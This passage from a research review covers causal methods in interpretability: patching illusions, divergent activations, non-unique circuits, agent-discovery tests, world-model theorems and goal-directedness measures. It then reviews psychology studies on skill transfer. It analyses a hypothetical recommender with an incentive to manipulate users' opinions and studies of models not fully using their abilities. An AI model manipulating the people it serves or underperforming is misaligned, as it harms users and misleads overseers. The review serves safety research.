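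In the residual stream, all three patches had a strong effect. In the MLP layer, patching the chosen direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it depended on a part of that direction that is disconnected from the output, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the right name's lead. The test prompts used new names, places and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain this. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective direction after giving the layer random weights.

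The same pattern appeared with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why a well-known method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent information. In their view, a patch that switches 4.2 per cent of answers has found nothing. They say the reduction in the lead can mislead, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent without changing any answer. Makelov and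 colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three patches of this strength together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part of the correct direction, *h*₃, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output is lower because they don't rescale the shortened direction to its full length. If we rescale it, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5, but the illusory direction also gives 5. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, though it is more informative in a layer with hundreds of outputs.

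The two teams agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their patches succeeded 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. The dispute is mostly about what a successful patch shows. The direction in the MLP layer gives some control over the answer. But if the model normally got the names' positions from this layer, patching the whole layer should have moved the answer towards the wrong name, and it did not. Two signals in the layer could cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in every MLP layer where such a direction exists.

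### States the network never reaches

The misleading patch in the three-unit network produces the state (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce because *h*₂ is always zero. Patching the correct unit, *h*₃, also produces a state that no input can, (1, 0, 5), because *h*₁ and *h*₃ are always equal. The second patch is harmless because *h*₁ does not affect the output.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a study from November 2025, shows that it is hard to intervene on a network without producing activations unlike its natural ones. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Something similar can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. In tests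 on real models, three common methods all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search.

A small worked example in the study shows how this can mislead even when a patch appears to succeed. A layer takes in four numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

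unit 1 = 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5

unit 2 = *b* − 0.5

unit 3 = *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

The network outputs "A" if any unit is above zero and "B" otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on unit 2. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on no units. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Patching either B state by adding this difference changes the output to A. But the first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which turns on only unit 3, and that unit is off for every natural input. If we move this patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the output returns to B. The patch therefore gives no evidence about how the network normally classifies inputs as A.

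The damage can also go unnoticed. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it gives a third answer that the unpatched network would not give there. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which is rarely possible.

People trained to analyse medical data learn to distrust estimates of a treatment's effect on kinds of patients who never receive it. In a network, a researcher can create the missing case and get a precise answer, with no warning that the case is unnatural. As a partial remedy, the study adds a penalty when training the search, to keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the hypothesised variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small penalties reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy. On an artificial task, directions found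 with the penalty also worked better on unfamiliar classes. The study offers no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence, and a hidden route may still be active even when divergence is reduced.

### Several explanations for the same results

Identification means showing that the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one answer to a causal question. A researcher can trivially identify the effect of one activation on one prompt by running the experiment, but identifying which algorithm a network uses is much harder.

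*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests how bad the problem can get, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of this network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways. The researchers then chose two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found both, with 159 perfect matches between algorithm and neurons in total.

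As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not resolve this ambiguity.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so many wrong explanations will fit. When a network had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Running a circuit on its own also shows only that it could perform the computation, not that it does so in the intact network. But interchange interventions inside the intact network did not single out one algorithm either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the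 problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

Whether the difference between two explanations of a model's behaviour matters depends on the purpose. Suppose one explanation is that the model refuses requests because it recognises harm, and the other is that it reacts to certain words. Both may predict its responses to familiar prompts equally well, but they would predict different responses to a harmful request in innocent language.

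### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also use their refusal example to set out what evidence at each of Pearl's levels would support:

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations in a layer predict refusal | Someone can read refusal off this layer | The model computes refusal here |
| Intervention: overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new ways of tricking the model |
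| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse one harmful prompt it answered | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

Even a claim at the right level may not be identified. Suppose adding a direction to a model's activations reliably makes it refuse requests. The direction gives control over refusal, but it may mix several concepts, and other directions may also cause refusal. To show that the direction is a variable the model uses, a researcher would need further evidence, such as that adding it works on different kinds of prompts and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

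Joshi and colleagues say that showing a component was *necessary* for an answer requires counterfactual evidence, which they consider very hard to obtain. In a deterministic network, rerunning the prompt without the component provides this evidence, although backup components can make the result harder to interpret. Showing that a mechanism is unique is harder because it requires ruling out others. Joshi and colleagues attribute the overstated claims in their pilot study to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

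*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should state their assumptions, as economists do. It lists three for activation patching: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour being studied. Self-repair can violate the first assumption, the subspace illusion can violate the second, and the dispute over the 4.2 per cent figure for GPT-2 was partly about the third. Lin and Liu ask researchers to test at least one core assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

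Lin and Liu's audit found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of 30 papers. This is weak evidence that researchers neglect these assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the result does not estimate how common such sections are. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section of the main text. A smaller audit of the main text of ten papers also found no dedicated sections, but six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. Only one person coded those ten. The field has no custom of writing such sections, so researchers may think about the assumptions without writing one.

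Lin and Liu also report that between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers presented a good score on some test as if it established the causal claim. The number depends on how they resolved disagreements between the two coders. Agreement was moderate on this item and low on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, where the coders gave the same answer for 57 per cent of papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Some of the criticism is unfair, because Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for never engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

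Under the stricter rule, only two of the seven papers on activation patching treated a score as proof, compared with all three papers on causal abstraction, the approach most closely tied to Pearl's theory. Three papers are far too few for a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that knowing the theory well is enough to prevent these mistakes. Lin and Liu suggest that the patching papers benefited from earlier work on illusions and other failures.

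Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses the narrower problem that researchers often report a single score without saying how uncertain it is. Asiaee proposes specifying which prompts and interventions the score averages over, then attaching a confidence interval. The choice of interventions matters because a simple model may match a network when researchers swap one variable in ten but not when they swap half. By a standard formula, about 740 randomly chosen tests are enough to estimate such an average to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, if the researcher fixes the number in advance. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid when researchers check the results as they go and stop when they have seen enough. This approach makes the score more trustworthy but does not establish what it means, since a researcher could measure the effect of an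 illusory direction very precisely.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

Interpretability researchers found many of these problems themselves. Wang and colleagues reported backup heads in the same paper as their circuit. Nanda co-authored the study of the subspace illusion, the later work on self-repair and the guide to patching errors. Christopher Potts, one of the developers of distributed alignment search, co-authored the study of divergent activations. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the field's own discoveries and present their contribution as a common framework for known problems.

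A more radical reply is to worry less about finding the true mechanism. Nanda and colleagues proposed *pragmatic interpretability* in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, then judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. A method for detecting deception, for example, would be judged by whether it catches deceptive answers, not by whether it produces a tidy set of features. This avoids much of the argument about identification, because two equally useful explanations can both be acceptable. Wu and colleagues could similarly defend a direction that gives reliable control, regardless of how it works inside the network.

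Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Sparse autoencoder features that worked as detectors on one dataset have failed on another, and edits to a model's facts have failed when someone rephrased the question. A pragmatist can answer that researchers should test on different data and rephrased questions, which is a good answer when such tests are possible. But a company may want to know how a model will behave in a situation that it cannot safely stage or that does not exist yet. It then needs some reason to think the method will still work there, and knowing the mechanism would provide one.

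### Causal habits and knowledge of networks

Causal training is most useful when researchers plan an experiment and write up its results. Someone used to Pearl's definitions will ask whether an effect is direct or total, which comparison it rests on, and which other explanations predict the same result. Asking these questions could have prevented some of the overstatements that Joshi and colleagues describe.

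They would not have revealed how networks actually respond to interventions. McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate the removal of components, when two measures that should have agreed did not. Makelov and colleagues could recognise an illusion because they knew which dimensions of an MLP layer are disconnected, and because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads pass on the positions of names. The choice of replacement output also matters. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where it contributed most. Setting its output to zero triggered the rescaling effect every time, while replacing it with the head's output from another text did so 91 per cent of the time.

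An incentive analyst moving into interpretability will therefore probably understand papers like these quickly but make many of the same mistakes as other beginners when running experiments. A good exercise would be to repeat the GPT-2 experiment, starting with the direction in the MLP layer and its 46.7 per cent effect. The analyst would probably think to ask what else could explain the result, but would need experience with networks to know to patch the whole layer, remove the disconnected part and try random weights.

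## Testing whether a trained system has a predicted incentive

A trained system may not behave as an influence diagram predicts, or may get good results for an unintended reason. Only experiments on the trained system can show whether either has happened, and a researcher needs some idea of the possible policies to choose those experiments.

### Two agents that look alike

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. Their agents walked through a T-shaped maze to collect a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor was either sand or grass. They trained agent A only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. They trained agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill position.

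In the mazes that agent A knows, nobody could tell the two apart by watching. The difference appeared when the researchers moved the pill at random, without changing the floor:

| How often the agent goes the right way (%) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The pill happens to be on the left | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| The researchers set the pill to the left | 53.6 | 99.6 |
| The researchers set the pill to the right | 47.3 | 99.6 |

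Agent A was following the floor. When the researchers set the floor type themselves, agent A went left 99.6 per cent of the time on one type and right 98.7 per cent of the time on the other. Agent B went each way about half the time.

The confounder here is whatever links the floor to the pill's position when someone sets up a maze. The *adjustment formula* removes its influence. Compare the ordinary conditional probability with the effect of an intervention, adding up over the two types of floor *f*:

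P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor *f*, pill left) × P(floor *f* | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor *f*, pill left) × P(floor *f*)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, the weight given to each floor. In agent A's mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so the first formula gives sand a weight of 1. The second gives each floor its overall frequency, here one half. An agent that always goes left on sand and right on grass would score 1 by the first formula and ½ by the second, close to agent A's figures. However, the second formula can't be calculated just from watching agent A in its usual mazes, because it requires knowing what the agent does on grass with the pill on the left. That combination never occurs in those mazes, so the researchers had to create it.

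An incentive analyst could have predicted the problem. In agent A's training mazes, following the pill and following the floor are both optimal, so there is no response incentive on the pill's position. In agent B's mazes, the floor carries no information, so every optimal policy responds to the pill's position. But the analyst would have to know about the correlation, because the graph alone admits a response incentive on the pill's position in both cases.

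### Asking whether a system would adapt

Agent B follows the pill, but a simple reflex could produce the same behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for whether a system acts for the sake of an outcome. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

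Their opening example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It steers left or right (*D*), but the floor is icy, so its final position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. If it steers right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing *p* or *q* can reverse the best choice:

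| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it steers right | Chance of cheese if it steers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which determines how the original variable depends on its direct causes. X̃ stands for the slipperiness *p*, Ũ for the cheese's usual location *q*, and D̃ for the mouse's decision rule. An intervention on *X* puts the mouse in a particular square on one occasion, whereas an intervention on X̃ changes the ice on every occasion, so the mouse has time to learn about the change and adapt.

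The test then has four steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and record which of the others respond. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so there are arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃.
2. For each of these arrows, cut the effects of the variable in question and see whether the agent still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops caring about the ice. It values its position only as a means. It still adapts to changes in Ũ, because *U* has no further effects to cut.
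3. Cut the effects of the suspected decision. If steering made no difference to where the mouse ended up, it would have no reason to adapt its steering to the cheese. A system that still adapted would be doing so for some other reason.
4. Label *D* a decision and *U* a utility, because the arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both checks.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, which no trained network does reliably. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

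The answer also depends on whether the system includes the training process. A policy that is fixed after training would not adapt to a change in the ice, but retraining would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. They count humans as agents partly because someone can tell a person that the consequences have changed. By the same reasoning, a language model that changes its choices when its prompt describes new consequences would pass the test even though its weights are frozen.

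"Mechanism" here means D̃, the whole rule that turns observations into decisions, however the system computes it. In "mechanistic interpretability", the word refers to how the system computes that rule, and two networks with quite different circuits can have the same D̃. Déletang and colleagues use the word in a third sense. They treat the agent as a black box but call their explanations mechanistic because the explanations identify causes of behaviour.

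### Mistakes in the diagram

The test can also expose errors in an incentive analysis. *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded from the graph that the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies often fit such models to records of past users, whose opinions were already changing in response to what they saw. If people became easier to influence, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's best policy. The recommender would be adapting to how its posts influence people, which the original graph does not show.

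They conclude that an analyst can trust graphical incentive analysis only if no mechanism other than the agents' own decision rules responds to another mechanism. This is a serious restriction in practice, because AI systems often include parts fitted to data about the rest of the system. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers, so this correction comes from inside the field.

### What a capable agent must know

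An agent cannot deliberately exploit its influence on something unless it has information about that influence. Two theorems show that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a great deal about how their environment works.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision in an environment described by a causal influence diagram. Someone changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent about the change. If the agent always chooses optimally after such changes, then for almost all diagrams its choices reveal the complete causal graph and probabilities of all variables upstream of its utility. If the agent gets slightly less than the best expected utility, its choices reveal an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links.

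The proof infers causal effects, without measuring them directly, from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly guessing whether *Y* is 0 or 1, and we want to know the probability that *Y* = 1 under do(*X* = 1). We tell the agent that with probability *m* someone will set *X* to 1, and otherwise someone will set *Y* to 0. As *m* increases, a good guesser switches from 0 to 1 when *Y* = 1 becomes more likely than not. If it switches at *m* = 0.625, then 0.625 times the unknown probability equals 0.5, so the unknown probability is 0.8.

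The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, as when a model predicts a grade or diagnoses a disease. This assumption simplifies the proof, and Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold more widely. But the assumption excludes the recommender that changes opinions, and every other case in which an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on part of its environment.

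Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another, and fixed rules. The agent accepts goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate *P* with an error of at most

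√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent either-or goals and infers from its choice which goal is more likely to succeed. For *P* = 0.5 and goals of 201 steps, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent is optimal, and at most 0.07 if it succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent. For a rare event with *P* = 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore be unaware that its actions cause an accident in rare cases.

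Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act at random.

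These results show that the policy contains information about the environment, but not where in the network that information is. They give interpretability researchers some reason to hope for a clear representation of the environment in one layer, but do not guarantee one. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they do not show that an agent uses the model to plan. The theorems also do not show what an agent is trying to do. For example, a recommender that can pursue many long-term goals among its users must have information about how posts change their opinions, whichever goal it is pursuing.

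Interpretability researchers usually test for a world model by editing an internal representation and checking whether behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues also argue that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such edits comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. The criticism applies to anyone who takes the adaptation for granted, but most researchers who run the experiment are testing whether it happens, and the network could fail to adapt.

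### Measuring how hard a system tries

Predictions about optimal agents are more useful for systems that make full use of their abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

If random choices would give a 15-centimetre tower and a model's own abilities would allow 17 centimetres, a model that stacks blocks to 16 centimetres scores 0.5. The score separates effort from skill, because a model with poor skills that uses them fully still scores 1.

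One study estimated what a model could achieve by testing it on each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool as often as it liked. The model first did only the height estimation, and a simulation then used its typical errors to predict how well it should do on the full task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. None of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, was clearly making full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models are now far out of date, and the scores concern only the goal in the prompt, which a model might neglect because training also taught it to be brief.

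In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise, proposed by MacDermott and colleagues in 2024, uses influence diagrams to rate a system by how well its decisions can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a given utility. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse's route cannot show whether it wants any. It is also unclear how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning by a certain margin. Looking inside the system does not remove this second problem, because researchers must decide what counts as having a goal before they can train a classifier to detect it.

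The objections are stronger against a general score than against a test of one predicted incentive. An analyst who suspects that a recommender is using its influence on opinions already has a specific goal to test and rival hypotheses to compare it with. If the cheese is missing, the experimenter can also add some and see whether the mouse changes course.

### Goals and rewards inside language models

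Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to combining the two fields in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, to navigate grids written out as text. In some grids, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal every time. In others, they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

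In incentive analysis, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on having the key in the first grids but not in the second. The model behaved as predicted in the first grids, but in the second it sometimes pursued the key anyway, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. The absence of an incentive is therefore poor evidence that a trained model will not pursue something.

Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers to decode the model's representation of the grid from its activations. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal for the decoded grid. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right in the decoded one, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. This figure probably overstates the share of failures with that cause, because some wrong moves would look right in almost any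 inaccurate representation.

Their patching experiments were preliminary and mostly unsuccessful. When they patched in activations from a grid with the agent or goal in another place, the model's choice changed only if they patched every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The classifiers had found information in single layers, but patching did not show that the model used it there.

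Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a later study of the same model by an overlapping team, borrow an idea from decision theory to separate two kinds of failure. They decode the model's beliefs about its situation and infer from its past choices how much it values each outcome. They then split the expected loss from its action into two parts:

- The *belief-action gap* is what the model loses by not choosing the best action given its beliefs.
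- The *value of perfect information* is what it could still gain from knowing its true situation before choosing.

The second part is the incentive analyst's value of information, calculated from beliefs decoded from an agent's network. When the agent reasoned before acting, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, meaning its actions fitted the decoded beliefs better. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because those beliefs had become vaguer. These figures depend on a weak model of what the agent values, which predicted only 29.2 per cent of its choices in new situations before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four moves.

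Okcu and colleagues also replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, and the model's action followed the transplanted text. Editing its activations during the reasoning gave them little control over the action. For models that reason in words, it may be easier to test for an incentive in the text than in any single layer.

The largest effect of an internal intervention comes from Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, then picked out the 1 per cent of neurons on which the classifier relied most, which they call *value neurons*. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, setting these neurons to zero in one layer at a time cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per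 cent across the four layers they tried. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. They also tested recall of facts in one layer, and setting the value neurons to zero there hardly changed accuracy.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter for reasoning, but weak evidence that they represent a reward the model pursues. An estimate of whether an answer will be right might only measure confidence and play no role in choosing a goal. Xu and colleagues describe their causal evidence as preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and that setting those to zero could do general damage. A stronger test would give the model a choice between two approaches to a problem, raise the "value" of one, and check whether the model switched to it.

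### Combining a diagram with patching

None of these studies draws a formal incentive diagram, derives an incentive from it and then uses activation patching to look for that incentive in the network. A search found no other work from 2025 or 2026 that does all three.

Such a study could use the version of the recommender example in which political posts put users off, *U* = 2*O* − *D*, with a recommender that can tell which users are suggestible. Political posts score 1 for a suggestible user and −1 for anyone else, while apolitical posts score 0. The optimal policy shows political posts only to suggestible users, and according to the diagram, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

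The first test, following Kenton and colleagues, would be to retrain the recommender in a simulation where posts do not affect opinions and see whether it stops showing political posts. This test would miss the incentive if political posts were attractive in themselves, as in the earlier formula *U* = *D* + 2*O*, because the best policy would be the same with or without the influence on opinion. Reversing the influence, so that political posts made users less polarised, would reveal the incentive.

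In the second test, the researcher would find the activations in the original network that represent a user's suggestibility and patch them from a suggestible user's run into another user's. If the recommender then switched to political posts, it would be using that information. If it did not switch, the result would be hard to interpret, because single-layer patches had little effect in the grid worlds.

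Even a successful patch would leave two possible explanations. The network might work out how posts will change a user's opinion, or it might have learned the shortcut "show political posts to people like this". Based on the diagram, these can be distinguished by testing a suggestible user who is already fully polarised. Political posts can no longer change this user's opinion, so they score 1 and apolitical posts score 2. If training included no such users, a recommender that had learned the shortcut would still show this user political posts, while one that worked out their effect on opinion would not.

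## Evidence on whether skills transfer between fields

A study of transfer between incentive analysis and interpretability would need someone who can both derive an incentive from a diagram and patch a network. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying how far skill at one task helps people learn another. Their best-known experiments used puzzles and statistics problems, or studied graduate students in other subjects. They did not study AI researchers, so we can use their results to predict how well skills transfer between these two fields, but they don't measure it directly.

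### Near, far and negative transfer

*Near transfer* happens between similar tasks, as when knowing Spanish helps someone learn Italian. *Far transfer* happens between tasks that look unrelated, as when a chess player uses ideas from the game to plan a business. *Negative transfer* happens when earlier learning interferes with a new task, as when a British driver in France looks the wrong way at a junction. It usually fades with experience.

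Psychologists have long disagreed about how common far transfer is, partly because they meant different things by "far". Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, replaced the single scale with nine dimensions. Three describe what the learner transfers and six describe the change of setting. A move from incentive analysis to interpretability is short on some of them and long on others:

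| Dimension | Moving from incentive analysis to interpretability |
|---|---|
| Kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle) | Pearl's definitions carry over as principles, but the graph tests for incentives are procedures with little use inside a network |
| Kind of improvement (speed, accuracy or approach) | Probably faster reading of papers and better-chosen comparisons |
| Memory demands (using a skill on request or recognising unprompted that it applies) | Low when a paper cites Pearl, high when it uses its own vocabulary |
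| Knowledge domain | Close in mathematics, distant in subject matter |
| Physical setting | Much the same |
| Time between learning and use | Months or years |
| Purpose | Research in both |
| Social setting | Much the same |
| Medium | Mostly diagrams and proofs in one, code and plots in the other |

Barnett and Ceci concluded that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but that many important conditions remained untested. They also thought it misguided to estimate one average effect for all far transfer. Memory demands are the main concern for transfer between incentive analysis and interpretability.

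### Noticing that an old solution applies

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at full strength it also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through. A weaker ray harms neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

Some students read a story before trying to solve a medical puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but every road to it has mines that a large force would set off and small groups would not. He sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, 76 per cent of its readers solved the puzzle at least in part, compared with 8 per cent of students who read no story.

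The more revealing experiment tested whether students would use the story without a hint. They memorised it along with two irrelevant stories, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the puzzle. When given a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 students solved it, compared with 3 out of 15 without the hint. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The hint did not specify which story to use or how, but it was enough to make students look for a connection.

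These groups were tiny, but later work has found the same pattern. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise this work and its 1983 sequel as showing that about 10 per cent of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30 per cent after reading one, and roughly another 50 per cent once they get the hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also replicated the benefit of the hint.

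Gick and Holyoak also varied how well the story matched the puzzle. In one version, the general divides the army in the same way, but only to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The paragraph describing the solution was almost word for word the same, yet only 49 per cent of people who read this version solved the puzzle, even with a hint. A shared solution was less useful when the problems differed. Skill may therefore transfer less easily between incentive analysis and interpretability, which share formulas but use them for different problems.

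The experiments also showed signs of negative transfer. In one, students had to propose their own ways to capture the fortress, and many suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Of these students, 42 per cent then suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. That treatment fails because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Even with the good analogy, the original fortress story, students proposed fewer other treatments, an average of 1.2 compared with 2.1 for students without a story. An incentive analyst who recognises a patching result as a natural indirect effect has found the right formula, but may be slower to think of explanations that the formula doesn't suggest, such as self-repair.

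People are more likely to notice an analogy if they study more than one example. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether people transfer a solution more readily after extracting a general pattern from particular stories. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that two stories produced more transfer than one in that study, and that people who described the common pattern well were more likely to use it. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing examples during learning the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. Reading the same examples one at a time, as most students do, works less well.

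### Teaching a general rule

The fortress story is a single example that people have to generalise for themselves. Causal modelling is a set of general rules, and there is better evidence that people can apply rules to new subjects.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, spent about 25 minutes teaching people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable estimates. The 347 participants in the main experiment then answered open questions on topics ranging from slot machines to choosing a college.

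| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas (%) | Share of those answers that used them well (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 54 |
| One-sentence definition | 44 | 58 |
| Worked examples | 54 | 66 |
| Explanation of the rule | 56 | 67 |
| Explanation and worked examples | 64 | 71 |

Training helped about equally with every type of question, even though all the worked examples were of one type. It made people only slightly more likely to object to sample size when they shouldn't. On three questions where the sample was large enough, about 16 per cent of trained people wrongly said it was too small, compared with 10 per cent of untrained people.

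The main obstacle was again noticing that a question called for statistics. Across all groups, people used statistics in 75 per cent of answers about obviously random events, such as lotteries, but in only 33 per cent of answers about personal judgements. When they thought statistically, the quality of their answers did not differ significantly between types of question.

This experiment made it easier to notice that the law of large numbers applied than it would be in real life. Trained participants took the test immediately after the training, and its instructions told them that the law might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that immediate testing probably made the training look more general than it was.

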